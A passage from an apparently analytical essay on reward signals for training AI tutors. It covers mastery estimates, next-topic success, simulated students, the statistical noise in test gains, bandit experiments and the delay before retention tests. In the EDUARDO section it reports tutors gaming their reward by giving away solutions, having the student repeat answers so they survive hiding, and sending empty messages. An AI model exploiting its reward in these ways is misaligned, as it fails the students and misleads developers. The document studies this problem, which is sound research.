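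When the program simulates possible sequences of problems, it gets 1 point if a problem's difficulty suits the student's estimated skill and loses a quarter of a point for each level the problem is too easy or too hard. A program rewarded for mastery would have chosen the hardest problems every time, because the model assumes that harder problems always teach more. Chung and colleagues chose their reward on the theory that students learn most, and stay engaged, when problems are just within their reach.

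Chung and colleagues did not use the final exam for any of this, and outside graders marked it. Among the 770 of 1,047 enrolled students who remained in the analysis, the adaptive group scored 0.15 SD higher on that exam. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and made more attempts, which Chung and colleagues think explains most of the gain.

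This exam result is better evidence than CK-12's, because a system can't raise an exam score by making practice easier. But it doesn't establish how much the chats and code edits contributed, since no group had an adaptive order based on simpler signals. In Chung and colleagues' simulations, removing the features that came from the language model reduced the average reward only from 0.942 to 0.935.

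### Success on the next topic

A practice platform can also measure transfer without a separate test. The LearnLM trial took place on Eedi, a maths platform whose short units build on one another in sequences of five. A student who gets the first question of a unit wrong receives either a written hint or a chat with a tutor, who may be a human alone or a human supervising LearnLM. The student then retries the same question and, if necessary, a similar one. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports success at three distances from the help:

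| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one correct answer in the unit after help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

On the second attempt, human tutors and LearnLM both lead the written hints by more than 25 points. By the next unit, the lead is about 5 points for human tutors and 10 for LearnLM. A developer who rewarded second attempts would greatly overestimate the benefit of tutoring and see little difference between human tutors and LearnLM.

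The next unit's first question is a more trustworthy signal because the student answers it before getting any help with it. The tutor can't raise the score by giving away the previous answer. The signal also takes almost no extra work to collect. The LearnLM team used it because it came from students' daily work, so they didn't have to write new tests or wait for the next round of exams. They used it to evaluate a finished tutor, but a developer could also use it as a reward. Each session would produce one right or wrong answer to a question with four options, so the developer would need to average the reward over many sessions. Because the trial chose a tutor separately for each session, it could not measure the effect of spending months with the same tutor.

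Eedi does not treat the measure as a substitute for an outside test. Eedi's *Launched*, which announces a second trial with 1,525 students, describes the first findings as "signposts, not conclusions". The trial's registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), makes a standardized maths test the main outcome and lists success on the next question as a secondary one. Each student stays with one kind of support throughout. Because the trial collects both measures for the same students, it could show whether the support that does best on the next question also does best on the test. A developer would need to know this before using success on the next question as a reward.

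### When the model of the student is wrong

Critics object that an estimate of mastery is only as good as the model behind it, and that training pushes a tutor to exploit any mistake in the model that raises its reward. Basic knowledge tracing makes some obvious mistakes. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) explains that it assumes students never forget a skill they have mastered, and that mastering one skill has no effect on another. Under the first assumption, a tutor whose students forgot everything within a week would lose no reward. Practice scores can also mislead about lasting learning. *StanBKT* (2026) includes a probability of forgetting, but a developer can estimate it well only from students who return to a skill after a break.

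Hints cause a subtler problem. Mira's estimate rose from 0.4 to 0.79 because the model sets the chance of a correct answer from a student without mastery at only 20%. If the tutor had just given her a hint that raised this chance to 70%, her correct answer would be much weaker evidence of mastery, and the estimate should rise only to 0.54. A model that ignores the hint would give the tutor a reward of 0.39 when the evidence supports 0.14, and it would over-reward the tutor every time the tutor nearly gave away an answer.

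Developers can fix this problem by counting only the answers students give before receiving help. CK-12's ability estimate uses only first attempts, and Eedi's next-topic measure is similar. Supporters can also reply that the model doesn't have to be accurate about each student, as long as it ranks the tutor's actions correctly. In Chung and colleagues' data, the number of serious attempts explained just 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, though the total number of attempts explained only 8%. Such a signal is a poor measure of one student's learning, but if its errors are random, they average out over thousands of students.

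Collecting more data will not average out errors that depend on what the tutor does. In Atkinson's experiment, the program taught far less when it wrongly assumed that all words were equally hard. Practice data alone may not reveal such an error, because the developer interprets the data with the same faulty model. In practice, the developer can train the tutor on the estimate and give some students an independent test, as Chung and colleagues did with their exam. If a new policy raises the estimate but not the test score, the developer knows that the model needs repair.

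## The case for training on simulated students and testing on real ones

A tutor in training has to try things that may not work. If it learns from real students, some of them are taught by a policy that has learned very little, as the first children in Ruan and colleagues' study were. Simulated students lose nothing from a bad lesson, so some developers train only on them and keep real students for testing the finished tutor. This also makes the final test more trustworthy, because a tutor that was never rewarded for real test scores has had no chance to learn tricks that raise them without teaching.

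### What a simulated student makes possible

The simulated student is usually a second language model that writes the learner's side of the conversation and then takes the test. It can take the test immediately, and it never drops out. It can also take the same test many times because it keeps no memory of earlier attempts. The developer can restart it from the same point, as group-based training requires.

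Simulated sessions are also much cheaper. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent $5.33 on each maths-tutoring conversation between an adult and an AI model, while a simulated conversation cost between 2 and 9 cents. A typical training run by Macina and colleagues takes 10 to 12 hours and uses 25,600 dialogues, each followed by 16 test attempts. That is about 14 times as many dialogues as Bassen and colleagues had learners in their policy group.

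Simpler models of students have already worked well in this role, in Atkinson's vocabulary tutor and in Chung and colleagues' Python course. But those developers fitted their models to data from earlier students. Developers usually haven't done this for a language model playing a student, so it is much less certain that the model resembles real learners.

### Rewarding success on the same problem

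TutorRL, the system that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues built, shows the basic method. The tutor is a small language model, and the student is another, Llama 3.1 8B. After the conversation, the student attempts the problem several times, with everything the tutor wrote still in view. A third model then judges whether the tutor gave away the answer and whether it was helpful. The reward is

solve rate − λ × (1 if any judgement is negative, otherwise 0)

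where λ is a penalty that the developer chooses. Suppose λ is 0.75. A tutor that gives away the answer and gets a solve rate of 80% earns 0.05, while one that gives good hints and gets 40% earns 0.40.

With no penalty for giving away solutions, the trained tutor raised the student's solve rate by 36.2 percentage points, mostly by giving them away. With the penalty weight λ at 0.75, the solve rate rose by 25.3 points and the tutor gave away the solution in 10.6% of dialogues. With λ at 1.5, the solve rate rose by 21.2 points and the tutor gave away the solution in 5.4% of dialogues. The test counts copied answers as learning, and the penalty has to offset this, so the developer has to find a good balance by trial and error.

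### Testing on a problem the tutor never saw

Macina and colleagues changed the test instead. Their method, EDUARDO, works as follows:

1. Before training, a language model rewrites each maths problem with new numbers or a new story but the same method of solution. One original asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and its variant asks the same about 34,034. The program keeps a variant only if the model can solve it afresh and it is about as hard as the original.
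2. The student attempts the variant 16 times without help. The share it gets right is the pre-test score. This student is also Llama 3.1 8B, and it is "frozen", meaning that training never changes it.
3. The tutor and the student discuss the original problem. The tutor sees neither the variant nor the official solution.
4. The program replaces everything the tutor wrote with the word "hidden". The student then attempts the variant another 16 times with only its own messages in view, like a pupil who may take their own notes into an exam but not the teacher's.
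5. The program calculates the normalized gain from the two scores, or the plain difference if the score fell. A rise from 3 of 16 correct attempts to 8 of 16 gives (0.5 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875) = 0.38, and a fall from 3 to 2 gives −0.06.
6. A separate language model checks two pass-or-fail conditions. Everything the tutor said must be correct, and the tutor must not have handed over the solution. If the dialogue fails either condition, the reward is −0.2, however well the student did.

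A tutor fails the second condition if it names the key method before the student has attempted anything, even in a question such as "What do you get when you factor out x?" Long messages also reduce a positive reward. If every message is twice the permitted length, the tutor keeps only half the gain.

The simulated student gets problems wrong because it is a fairly weak model, not because it was told to act confused, so the tutor has to find and fix real errors.

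The first five steps alone didn't stop the tutor from giving away solutions, even though it can't raise the score by stating an answer that the student won't see and that doesn't fit the new problem. When Macina and colleagues trained their smallest tutor without the pass-or-fail conditions, it handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% with them. The simulated gain was almost the same, 0.23 without the conditions and 0.25 with them.

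The new test removed the benefit of giving away the solution but didn't penalize it. The student gained about as much by copying a method as by working it out, and whatever it copied into its own messages was still available during the test. Because giving away the solution made no difference to the reward, training didn't discourage it. This evidence comes from a single training run of each version, so the exact percentages may differ in other runs, but the gap between versions in how often the tutor gave away the solution is large.

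Tutors also found ways to exploit the reward during development. Some told the student the answer and asked it to repeat the answer, so that the answer would still be visible after the hiding. Others sent messages with no content and were rewarded for the gain the student made on its own.

Simulated gain was also poor at separating good tutors from bad ones. On 494 new problems, the competent tutors all had gains between 0.19 and 0.29. TutorRL and the untrained model it started from handed over the solution in 83% and 93% of dialogues, yet still achieved 0.13 and 0.14. (These rates are not comparable with the ones in the TutorRL study, where the same untrained model gave away the solution in only 29% of dialogues.)

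Macina and colleagues therefore use separate benchmarks to judge how well their tutors teach. In one, an automatic scorer compares a tutor's next message with what a human teacher wrote at the same point. Training raised the smallest tutor's win rate from 30% to 78%, and the largest tutor's from 82% to 89%. On conversations from Eedi, however, the largest tutor's win rate fell from 84% to 82%. The scorer rates only how good the teaching looks, so none of these results shows that a real student would learn more.

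### What the simulated student leaves out

Macina and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated student lacks human working memory, feelings and the misconceptions that children develop. A tutor trained on one such student may also learn to correct that student's particular weaknesses and be less useful to other students. The researchers suggest training on a varied group of simulated students.

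Some of the practical obstacles disappear only because the simulation leaves out their causes. A frozen model's notes never fade, so it would do as well a month later as it does today, and there is no need to wait for a retention test. The tutor therefore gets no extra reward for teaching in a way that lasts. A simulated student also can't get bored and leave, so no test scores go missing, but the tutor has no incentive to be interesting or kind. Encouraging remarks made up 1.7% of the largest tutor's moves before training and 2.0% after it.

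The short episodes had a clearer effect. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help and ask students to work alone, which benefits them over several problems. In EDUARDO, each conversation covers one problem and the reward comes straight afterwards, so working alone brings little benefit before the test. After training, the largest tutor had stopped asking for independent work altogether. Yet requests for students to justify their reasoning, another good practice, rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves, although they were not part of the reward. Episodes that cover several problems might bring independent work back, but the simulated student would then have to remember and forget realistically from one problem to the next.

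### Do simulated gains predict human gains?

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have checked whether the tutors that produce the largest gains in simulated students also produce the largest gains in real ones. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of language-model tutoring. Fourteen used simulated students and ten measured human learning, but only one met the review's standard for evidence of transfer or delayed retention.

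Developers usually check their tutors in other ways. *PEARL* (2026) trained a tutor on simulated students, then tested it with different simulators and asked teachers to compare its dialogues with other tutors' without knowing which tutor had produced them. *AdaTutor* (2026), which compares teaching strategies on simulated students, warns that its results "do not demonstrate human learning".

Some evidence suggests that language models can predict which questions students will find hard. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), the share of simulated students who answered each question correctly correlated with real students' results at between 0.40 and 0.78, depending on the model and the school grade. But this comparison covers what students know at one moment, whereas a tutor's reward depends on how they change after being taught.

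Simulated students look less convincing in conversation. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real chats between Eedi's human tutors and middle-school students, stopped them just before a student's message, and had models write that message. GPT-4.1, with a prompt adapted from TutorRL's, made the same kind of move as the real student, such as answering or asking for information, about half the time. When the real student made a mistake, GPT-4.1 made the same one in only 2% of cases. A much smaller model trained on real chats made the same kind of move 68% of the time and repeated the student's mistake in 5% of cases.

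Exact matches are a harsh standard, since two real students in the same position would often make different mistakes. A simulator could mispredict individual students and still rank tutors correctly. It is more worrying that the prompted models gave too many correct answers. Zhang, Ross and colleagues had a similar problem in *When Help is Unhelpful*. Their simulator learned with unnatural ease even after they showed it the full transcript of the child it was imitating, so they treat it as a placeholder. If almost any explanation works on the simulated student, the tutor will learn little about which explanations are better.

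The most encouraging result comes from Dou and colleagues, who checked whether simulated and real users lead to similar ratings of AI tutors. Across nine tutors and three levels of difficulty, the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.61 with a basic simulator and 0.77 when the simulator had a profile of how the real person wrote and behaved. They drew each profile from the conversation the simulator was about to imitate, so the match would probably be weaker for new people. The ratings were also of the conversation, and these can differ greatly from how much someone learned.

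Results for Google's LearnLM show how misleading a simulated gain could be. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested two versions of LearnLM on their simulated student, the student's solve rate rose by only 1.5 and 4.3 points, the smallest improvements of any model they tested. GPT-4o raised it by 33.1 points but gave away the solution in 35% of dialogues. A developer choosing a tutor by this simulated gain would have rejected LearnLM. Yet *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that real students did at least as well with supervised LearnLM as with human tutors. The comparison is imperfect because the supervisors may have improved LearnLM's messages, the version may have been different, and no real students used GPT-4o.

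Older simulated learners have a better record than language models. *TutorGym* (2025) describes programs that learn a skill from a few examples, as a student would. Some have predicted the results of teaching experiments, and others have reproduced the rate at which real students improve, without the programs being fitted to those students' data. Researchers have not yet directly compared language models with these programs on either task.

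### A comparison that would settle it

When training a tutor on simulated students, the most important requirement is that they react to different kinds of teaching as real students would. Adak and colleagues call this interventional fidelity and point out that a simulator good enough to rank questions by difficulty may be useless for judging a tutor that teaches by asking questions.

To test whether simulated gains predict real ones, researchers could rank several tutors by simulated gain and publish the ranking before randomly assigning real students to the same tutors. Each student would take a pre-test, an unaided test on new problems, and a retention test. If real gains put the tutors in the same order, simulated gain is a reasonable reward. Three tutors would not be enough, since a useless simulator would put them in the right order one time in six. With six tutors, the chance falls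 to one in 720. The tutors should also teach in clearly different ways, or real students' gains may be too similar to rank.

Two of those tutors could be EDUARDO's smallest model trained with the pass-or-fail conditions and the same model trained without them. Their simulated gains are almost equal, but one gives away the solution about twice as often as the other. If real students learn more from the tutor that gives it away less often, the simulated test fails to measure something important about teaching.

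A trial like this is possible in ordinary schools. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to different kinds of support for maths practice and tested them a week later on practised and unpractised material.

The trial should also include copies of one tutor saved at different stages of training. A simulator may rank ordinary tutors correctly but fail on a tutor that has learned to exploit the simulator's weaknesses over thousands of dialogues. If the simulated gain keeps rising from one copy to the next while real students' gains level off or fall, the developer will know that training has gone on too long.

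## How noisy test gains are and how many students they require

A developer who trains a tutor on real test gains needs to be able to tell from them which teaching worked better. Supporters of this approach think this is possible with enough students, but people who prefer practice signals or simulated students doubt that anyone can test enough real ones. The number required depends on how much of a student's gain is luck and how small a difference between two ways of teaching the developer hopes to detect.

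### Luck on a short test

Suppose Mira has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly on an eight-question test. On average, she would get 4.8 right. If she took many versions of the test without learning anything in between, her scores would have a standard deviation of √(8 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 1.4 questions, which is 17% of the marks. On a 20-question test, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 questions, or 11% of the marks.

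The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between students rather than luck. A standard formula, Kuder–Richardson 21, estimates it from the number of questions, the average score and the standard deviation. The scores that Ruan and colleagues report for the children who used their tutor in the main study give a reliability of about 0.76 for the pre-test and 0.79 for the post-test, which is respectable for eight questions.

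A gain is usually much less reliable than the two scores behind it. When scores on both tests are equally spread out, the formula is

reliability of the gain = (average reliability of the tests − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.80 and their scores correlate at 0.70, the gain score has a reliability of (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33.

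It falls so far because subtracting the scores cancels most of the real differences between students but none of the luck. Students who were ahead before the lesson are usually still ahead afterwards, whereas a student's luck on one test is unrelated to their luck on the other. If each test has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 is real and 0.2 is luck, the gain has a total variance of 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.70) = 0.6. Luck accounts for 0.4 of that, which leaves only 0.2 for real differences in how much students improved.

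With tests like these, two-thirds of the variation in reward between students would be due to luck. The tutor would be responsible for only part of the remaining third, since some students learn faster than others or get help at home.

The average gain can be reliable even when individual gains are not. If every student improved by exactly two questions, the gain would have a reliability of zero, because there would be no real differences between students' gains, yet a large group would show the improvement clearly. The average is much noisier in a small batch, such as the five children behind each of Ruan and colleagues' planned updates. If the children's scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.70, their gains would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 questions. The average of five would then vary by about 0.8 questions from batch to batch even if the tutor never changed, which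 is nearly as large as the average gain of 0.85 among all the children who used the tutor.

### How normalizing and clipping distort the reward

Normalized gain exaggerates small changes near full marks, and on a short test those changes are often luck. On an eight-question test, going from 7 to 8 correct answers gives a gain of +1, dropping from 7 to 6 gives −1, and going from 2 to 3 gives only 0.17.

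Macina and colleagues' fix, which uses the plain difference when a score falls, would cause a new problem on a short test with real children. Suppose a child starts with 7 out of 8 and is equally likely to go up or down by one question through luck. The reward is +1 half the time and −0.125 the other half, so it averages +0.44 even though the child has learned nothing.

Ruan and colleagues' reward counts any negative gain on a question as zero, so it gives a lot of credit for guessing. A child who guesses with even odds of being right has a one-in-four chance on each question of being wrong the first time and right the second. Over eight questions, that child gains two points on average without learning anything.

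Adding the same two points to every policy's reward wouldn't affect training, because updates depend only on differences in reward. But clipping also weakens the reward for real learning. The guessing child gets half the pre-test questions right by luck, and anything the tutor then teaches about those questions adds nothing to the reward. Clipping reduces the standard deviation due to luck from 2.0 points to 1.2, but that doesn't make up for losing half the signal. Clipping also removes the penalty for confusing a child about something the child already knew.

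### How many students one comparison takes

Researchers usually plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. Comparing two equal groups to this standard takes about 16/d² students per group (the table uses the more exact 15.7/d²), where d is the effect in standard deviations (SD). On Ruan and colleagues' test, 0.05 SD is about an eighth of a question, so a tutor with that effect would help about one child in eight get one more answer right.

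| Effect to detect | Post-test only | Raw gain | Post-test adjusted for pre-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 SD | 63 per group | 38 per group | 32 per group |
| 0.15 SD | 700 per group | 420 per group | 360 per group |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 per group | 3,800 per group | 3,200 per group |

The last two columns assume a correlation of 0.70 between pre-test and post-test scores. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), a regularly updated review of generative AI in maths teaching, makes the same assumption in its calculations. Adjusting for the pre-test means predicting each student's post-test score from their pre-test score and comparing how far the groups score above or below the predictions. This multiplies the number of students needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.70 reduces that number by 49%.

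Using the raw gain multiplies the number of students needed with the post-test alone by 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between pre-test and post-test scores. This factor is never smaller than 1 − r², the factor for adjusting for the pre-test by regression. If r is below 0.5, the raw gain takes more students than ignoring the pre-test, because subtracting the pre-test adds more noise than it removes.

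These figures help explain why Ruan and colleagues' main result was inconclusive. Children who used the tutor gained 0.42 questions more than the control group, or about 0.18 SD. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 260 children per group, even with a good pre-test adjustment. Because the study had 258 children in one group and 68 in the other, it was only about as precise as a study with 108 in each.

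The Python course in Taipei was much larger, but Chung and colleagues still estimated the effect of their adaptive problem order with a standard error of 0.072 SD, or 0.067 after adjusting for students' backgrounds, schools and grades. A trial with that precision would detect a true effect of 0.15 SD only 55% to 60% of the time. The adjustment helped less than in the table because the course had no initial Python test, only a survey in which students rated their own skill.

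Most trials of AI in teaching are far smaller. The 37 maths studies in *LLAMA LIMA* have a median of 66 participants, or about 33 per group. Chung and colleagues cite a similar figure, 35 to 37 per group, from an earlier review of ChatGPT studies. The journal retracted that review in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis. With 35 students per group and no pre-test adjustment, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.67 SD or more. Adjusting for pre-test scores lowers this threshold to about 0.48 SD.

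Whether a typical trial is sensitive enough depends on the true size of the effects. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate an average effect of 0.52 SD, which a typical trial could just about detect, but the larger studies in their analysis suggest a lower figure. The simple average of the study effects is 0.76 SD among the 19 studies with 66 participants or fewer, but 0.20 SD among the five with more than 200. The largest, with 1,628 participants, found 0.15 SD. Small studies may report larger effects because researchers are less likely to publish those that find nothing, although Strohmaier and colleagues' check for this found slight evidence against it. Small studies may also get more attention from enthusiastic teachers.

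Other estimates are lower. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which combines 1,840 results from 67 earlier reviews, estimates an average effect of 0.196 SD after correcting for severe publication bias, with a plausible range from zero to 0.323. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) estimates an average effect on learning of between 0.06 and 0.21 SD, depending on which single study the calculation leaves out.

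These figures mostly describe the effect of having an AI tool at all. Training compares slightly different versions of the same tutor, and their effects probably differ less. On CK-12, choosing hints well rather than at random raised students' estimated ability by only 0.02 to 0.08 SD. The bottom row of the table is probably the most relevant for a developer trying to improve a tutor that already works.

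### From one comparison to a whole training run

A trial requires one comparison between two finished tutors, but training requires one for every choice the policy might improve. Suppose a tutor makes 20 such choices, like whether to begin with a worked example, and the better option raises the average gain by 0.05 SD each time. If each choice needed its own two groups of 3,200 students, the developer would have to test 128,000 students.

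Training can make progress without meeting a trial's standard of proof at every step, however, as long as it moves in the right direction more often than the wrong one. With 35 students per option and a true difference of 0.05 SD, the better option will have the higher average post-test score about 58% of the time. About 180 comparisons of this size, all of the same two options, contain as much information as one trial with 6,300 students per group. Small batches are therefore useful, but they don't reduce the total number of students needed.

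The developer would need fewer students if it randomized all 20 choices independently within each student's lessons, so that one post-test provides evidence about all of them. In the best case, 6,400 students would be enough to test all 20. This works only if the value of each choice doesn't depend much on the others. That is plausible for choices about the design of separate lessons but doubtful for successive messages in a conversation, where a good hint depends on what the tutor has just said.

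Even a busy platform can have too little data when it has many options. Prihar, Haim and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Interpretable Personalized Learning*, used a bandit to choose which explanation or video to show students who asked for help on ASSISTments, an online learning platform. The reward was 1 if the student got the next graded problem right on the first attempt and 0 otherwise.

The bandit used Thompson sampling. For each explanation, it counts successes and failures and calculates a range of plausible success rates. It then draws one value at random from each range and shows the explanation with the highest draw. An explanation with two successes in three attempts has a wide range, so its draw may be far from 67%, while one with 200 successes in 300 has a narrow range and will nearly always draw a value close to 67%. The method therefore experiments a lot at first and less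 as evidence accumulates.

For two months, each time a student started a problem, the platform randomly decided whether to let the bandit pick the help or to pick it at random. Students got the next problem right 33.4% of the time after the bandit's choices and 33.1% of the time after random ones. With about 41,000 usable results in each group, that difference is roughly one standard error, so it may well be due to chance.

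The bandit had plenty of students but had to spread them over 2,923 problems, most with their own explanations, so it recommended each explanation an average of 6.5 times. After so few attempts, an estimated success rate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Distinguishing an explanation that works 33% of the time from one that works 38% of the time would take about 1,400 students per explanation.

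Prihar and colleagues give several reasons why so little data reached the bandit. Students asked for help on only about one problem in six, half of those requests were handled by random choice, and about a fifth produced no reward, for example because the student was on the assignment's last problem. Whole classes also tended to work on the same problems around the same time, and the bandit updated only at night. An explanation that suited one teacher's methods might then do badly with the next class.

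Schmucker and colleagues had hundreds of results for each option on CK-12 and achieved clear improvements, but even with that much data they found some outcomes too noisy to choose by. Both projects used rewards that came from ordinary practice within minutes. With the same number of options, a developer who waited for a pre-test and a post-test would have far fewer rewards for each one.

### Experiments that change as results come in

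Bandits and reinforcement learning move students towards whatever seems to be working. This benefits the students but makes the results harder to interpret. Rafferty, Ying and Williams (2019), in *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments*, measured this effect by simulating thousands of experiments with two teaching conditions. They chose the number of students so that an ordinary trial with an even split would detect a real difference 80% of the time.

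With Thompson sampling and the same number of students, the detection rate fell to 57% for outcomes that were either right or wrong, and to 49% for outcomes on a continuous scale, such as test scores. The rates fell mainly because Thompson sampling assigns few students to the condition that looks worse, so the estimate for that condition stays imprecise. Doubling the number of students raised the rates to 79% and 69%. When the true difference was large, 93% of the simulated experiments with continuous outcomes put at least two-thirds of the students in the better condition.

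The estimates were also biased. For continuous outcomes, a true effect of 0.20 SD was estimated at 0.30 SD on average. An option whose first few students happen to do badly is assigned few others, so its average tends to stay low, while one whose first few happen to do well is assigned more, which brings its average back down towards the true value. The estimated gap between a favoured option and a neglected one therefore tends to be too large. When the two conditions were equally good, a standard test reported a significant difference in 9.4% of the adaptive experiments, compared with 5.0% of the ordinary ones.

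Changes in who takes part can make this worse. Suppose stronger students start their homework early and weaker students start late, or the reverse. If the bandit changes its preference partway through, the two options will have taught different kinds of students, and one may look better for that reason alone. Rafferty and colleagues found that false alarms became more common when weaker students came first. Ruan and colleagues recruited from new sources as their study went on, so a comparison of the tutor's four kinds of reply in its logs could have the same problem. Their comparison with the control group is safer because the tutor's policy did not influence which children went into that group.

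One partial remedy is to start the bandit with an optimistic guess about every option. The first results from any option then tend to fall below the guess, so the bandit keeps switching and collects more balanced evidence. In the simulations, this raised the overall detection rate from 62% to 68%, with only a small loss to students. A pessimistic starting guess lowered the rate to 53%, and in 8% of those experiments the bandit assigned at least 99% of students to a single option.

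Another approach is to change the algorithm. Prihar, Sales and Heffernan (2023), in *A Bandit You Can Trust*, designed an algorithm that adapts to students while still allowing unbiased statistical analysis, and tried it on ASSISTments. Yang, Zhang and Rafferty, in *Adversarial bandits for drawing generalizable conclusions in non-adversarial experiments*, studied algorithms that don't assume an option's average result stays the same over time. The simplest safeguard is to let the policy adapt during training, then freeze it and compare it with the old policy on new students, split evenly at random between the two. This takes extra students but avoids having to correct the training data.

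### Getting by with fewer students

Longer tests reduce the number of students required, but only up to a limit. Lengthening a test from 8 questions to 18 would raise its reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 and the reliability of the gain from 0.33 to 0.53, provided the new questions were as good as the old ones. With pre-test adjustment, the developer would then need about a third fewer students. Even a perfectly reliable test would reduce the number required for the 8-question test by only about 63%, because students differ in how much they actually improve.

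An adaptive test, which chooses each question to suit the student's level, can achieve some of this without taking longer. In a standard model of testing, a question a student has a 50% chance of getting right provides almost three times as much information about their ability as one they have a 90% chance of getting right. An adaptive test can also give a student like Tom harder questions, so that he has room to improve.

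Pre-test adjustment costs nothing once students have taken both tests, and a developer can build it into the reward. In Ruan and colleagues' main study, the tutor group averaged 4.87 before and 5.72 after. If each extra question right on the pre-test predicted 0.7 more on the post-test, the reward would be

post-test − [5.72 + 0.7 × (pre-test − 4.87)]

A child who went from 2 to 4 with a predicted score of 3.7 would earn +0.3, and a child who stayed on 7 with a predicted score of 7.2 would earn −0.2. With raw gains, the same children would earn 2 and 0, and most of that difference would reflect where they started. The adjusted reward never divides by a small number, and it allows for the fact that very low scores tend to rise and very high scores tend to fall on a second test.

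Comparing fewer options reduces the number of students required the most. If 20 equally good options each have 35 students, the one with the highest measured gain will seem about 0.32 SD better than average by chance. With two options, the figure is 0.10 SD. A developer could therefore begin with a few options that experts expect to differ substantially, as Ruan and colleagues did with their four kinds of reply.

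A platform that already has thousands of explanations can instead pool them by type. If half of Prihar and colleagues' 41,000 randomly chosen supports had been videos and half written explanations, the data could have revealed a difference of about 1.3 percentage points between the two formats. But the platform couldn't use that result to choose which particular video to show.

Prihar and colleagues pooled results more flexibly, with a new bandit that uses a decision tree to group cases by features of the student, the problem and the explanation. Results for one explanation can then inform the choice of another. In a simulation based on real ASSISTments data, the new bandit achieved a 39.0% success rate, compared with 35.5% for the original bandit and 33.8% for random choice. Most of its advantage over the original bandit disappeared when each simulated day brought new problems (35.8% against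 35.6%) or new students (35.6% against 35.7%). Pooling may therefore help much less with unfamiliar material, which is where a platform with few results per option needs it most.

A developer could use these methods to find out whether real gains are a workable reward for a simple tutor, such as a policy that chooses among four teaching approaches for students with low, middling or high pre-test scores. With pre-test adjustment, detecting differences of 0.05 SD between approaches would take about 3,200 students for each of the 12 combinations of approach and score group, or 38,400 in total. The developer would then freeze the trained policy and test it on another 9,600 students against the policy from before training and one trained on the first group's practice answers instead of their test scores. This would bring the total to 48,000 students. If the approaches differed by 0.15 SD, about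 5,300 in total would be enough.

If the policy trained on test scores beat both of the others, that would justify using the tests for training, at least for tutors with few options. If it only matched the policy trained on practice answers, developers could train on practice answers and keep the tests for evaluation. Some platforms have enough students for such a trial. The ASSISTments data behind the simulation came from 62,056 students, but a trial would also have to persuade nearly that many to take both tests.

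## Delay, and the cost of testing retention and transfer

A tutor rewarded for what students remember after a month has to wait a month for every reward. Adding students makes the average gain more precise but doesn't shorten the wait. Supporters of practice signals think an earlier measurement can stand in for the later test. That depends on how well early results predict lasting ones, and few studies have included the delayed tests needed to find out.

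### How many updates fit into a year

If each update has to wait for the scores of students the current policy taught, the timing of the test limits how often the policy can change.

| When students take the test | Successive updates in a year | Time needed for 28 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 365 | 4 weeks |
| 30 days later | 12 | 2.3 years |
| End of semester | 2 | 14 years |

Ruan and colleagues' four-action policy still had not settled after 28 updates. The same-day figure assumes teaching every day of the year, and in a school it would be closer to 180. With a simulated student, a whole training run can take less than a day.

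Despite the delay, a platform that teaches 1,000 students a day would have 30,000 scores for each monthly update. These large batches suit a policy with a few fixed options, because the developer can try all of them at once on random groups of students, as Schmucker and colleagues did with hints on CK-12. A language-model tutor is harder to train this way because nobody can list every possible explanation in advance. The developer instead makes small changes to the model and builds on the ones that work, so each step needs results from the step before.

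The developer could also update the model every day, using the scores of students taught a month earlier. This would allow about 335 updates in the first year, but each would rely on scores from a version of the model that has since been updated about 30 times. If an update made the teaching worse, students would be taught that way for a month before the first affected scores came in.

### When the model changes before the scores arrive

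The language model underneath the tutor may be replaced before a delayed test can be given. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human tutors on preparation for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. The study ran for two months in the summer of 2026 and added new models as they came out. It included three successive versions of Google's Gemini Flash, and a fourth was available by the time the paper appeared. It used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in the maths part and Sonnet 5 in the verbal part.

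Northcutt and colleagues tested students only on the day of the lesson, partly because, they argue, a long retention study may describe tutors that are already out of date.

How much a developer loses by switching to a new model depends on what the scores were used to train. Changes to the language model's own weights generally can't be moved to a different model. A separate policy that chooses between, say, a hint and a guiding question is easier to keep, but the new model may write better hints, which would change how often a hint is the right choice. The developer can also train the new model on saved conversations and their scores, but those conversations show how students responded to the old model.

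Keeping the old model avoids these problems, but a developer who relied on semester exams would have made only two updates by the end of the year, both to a model that was by then a year old.

### Performance and learning

Psychologists such as Nicholas Soderstrom and Robert Bjork distinguish performance, what a student can do during or just after practice, from learning, the change that lasts. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did in Atkinson's vocabulary experiment.

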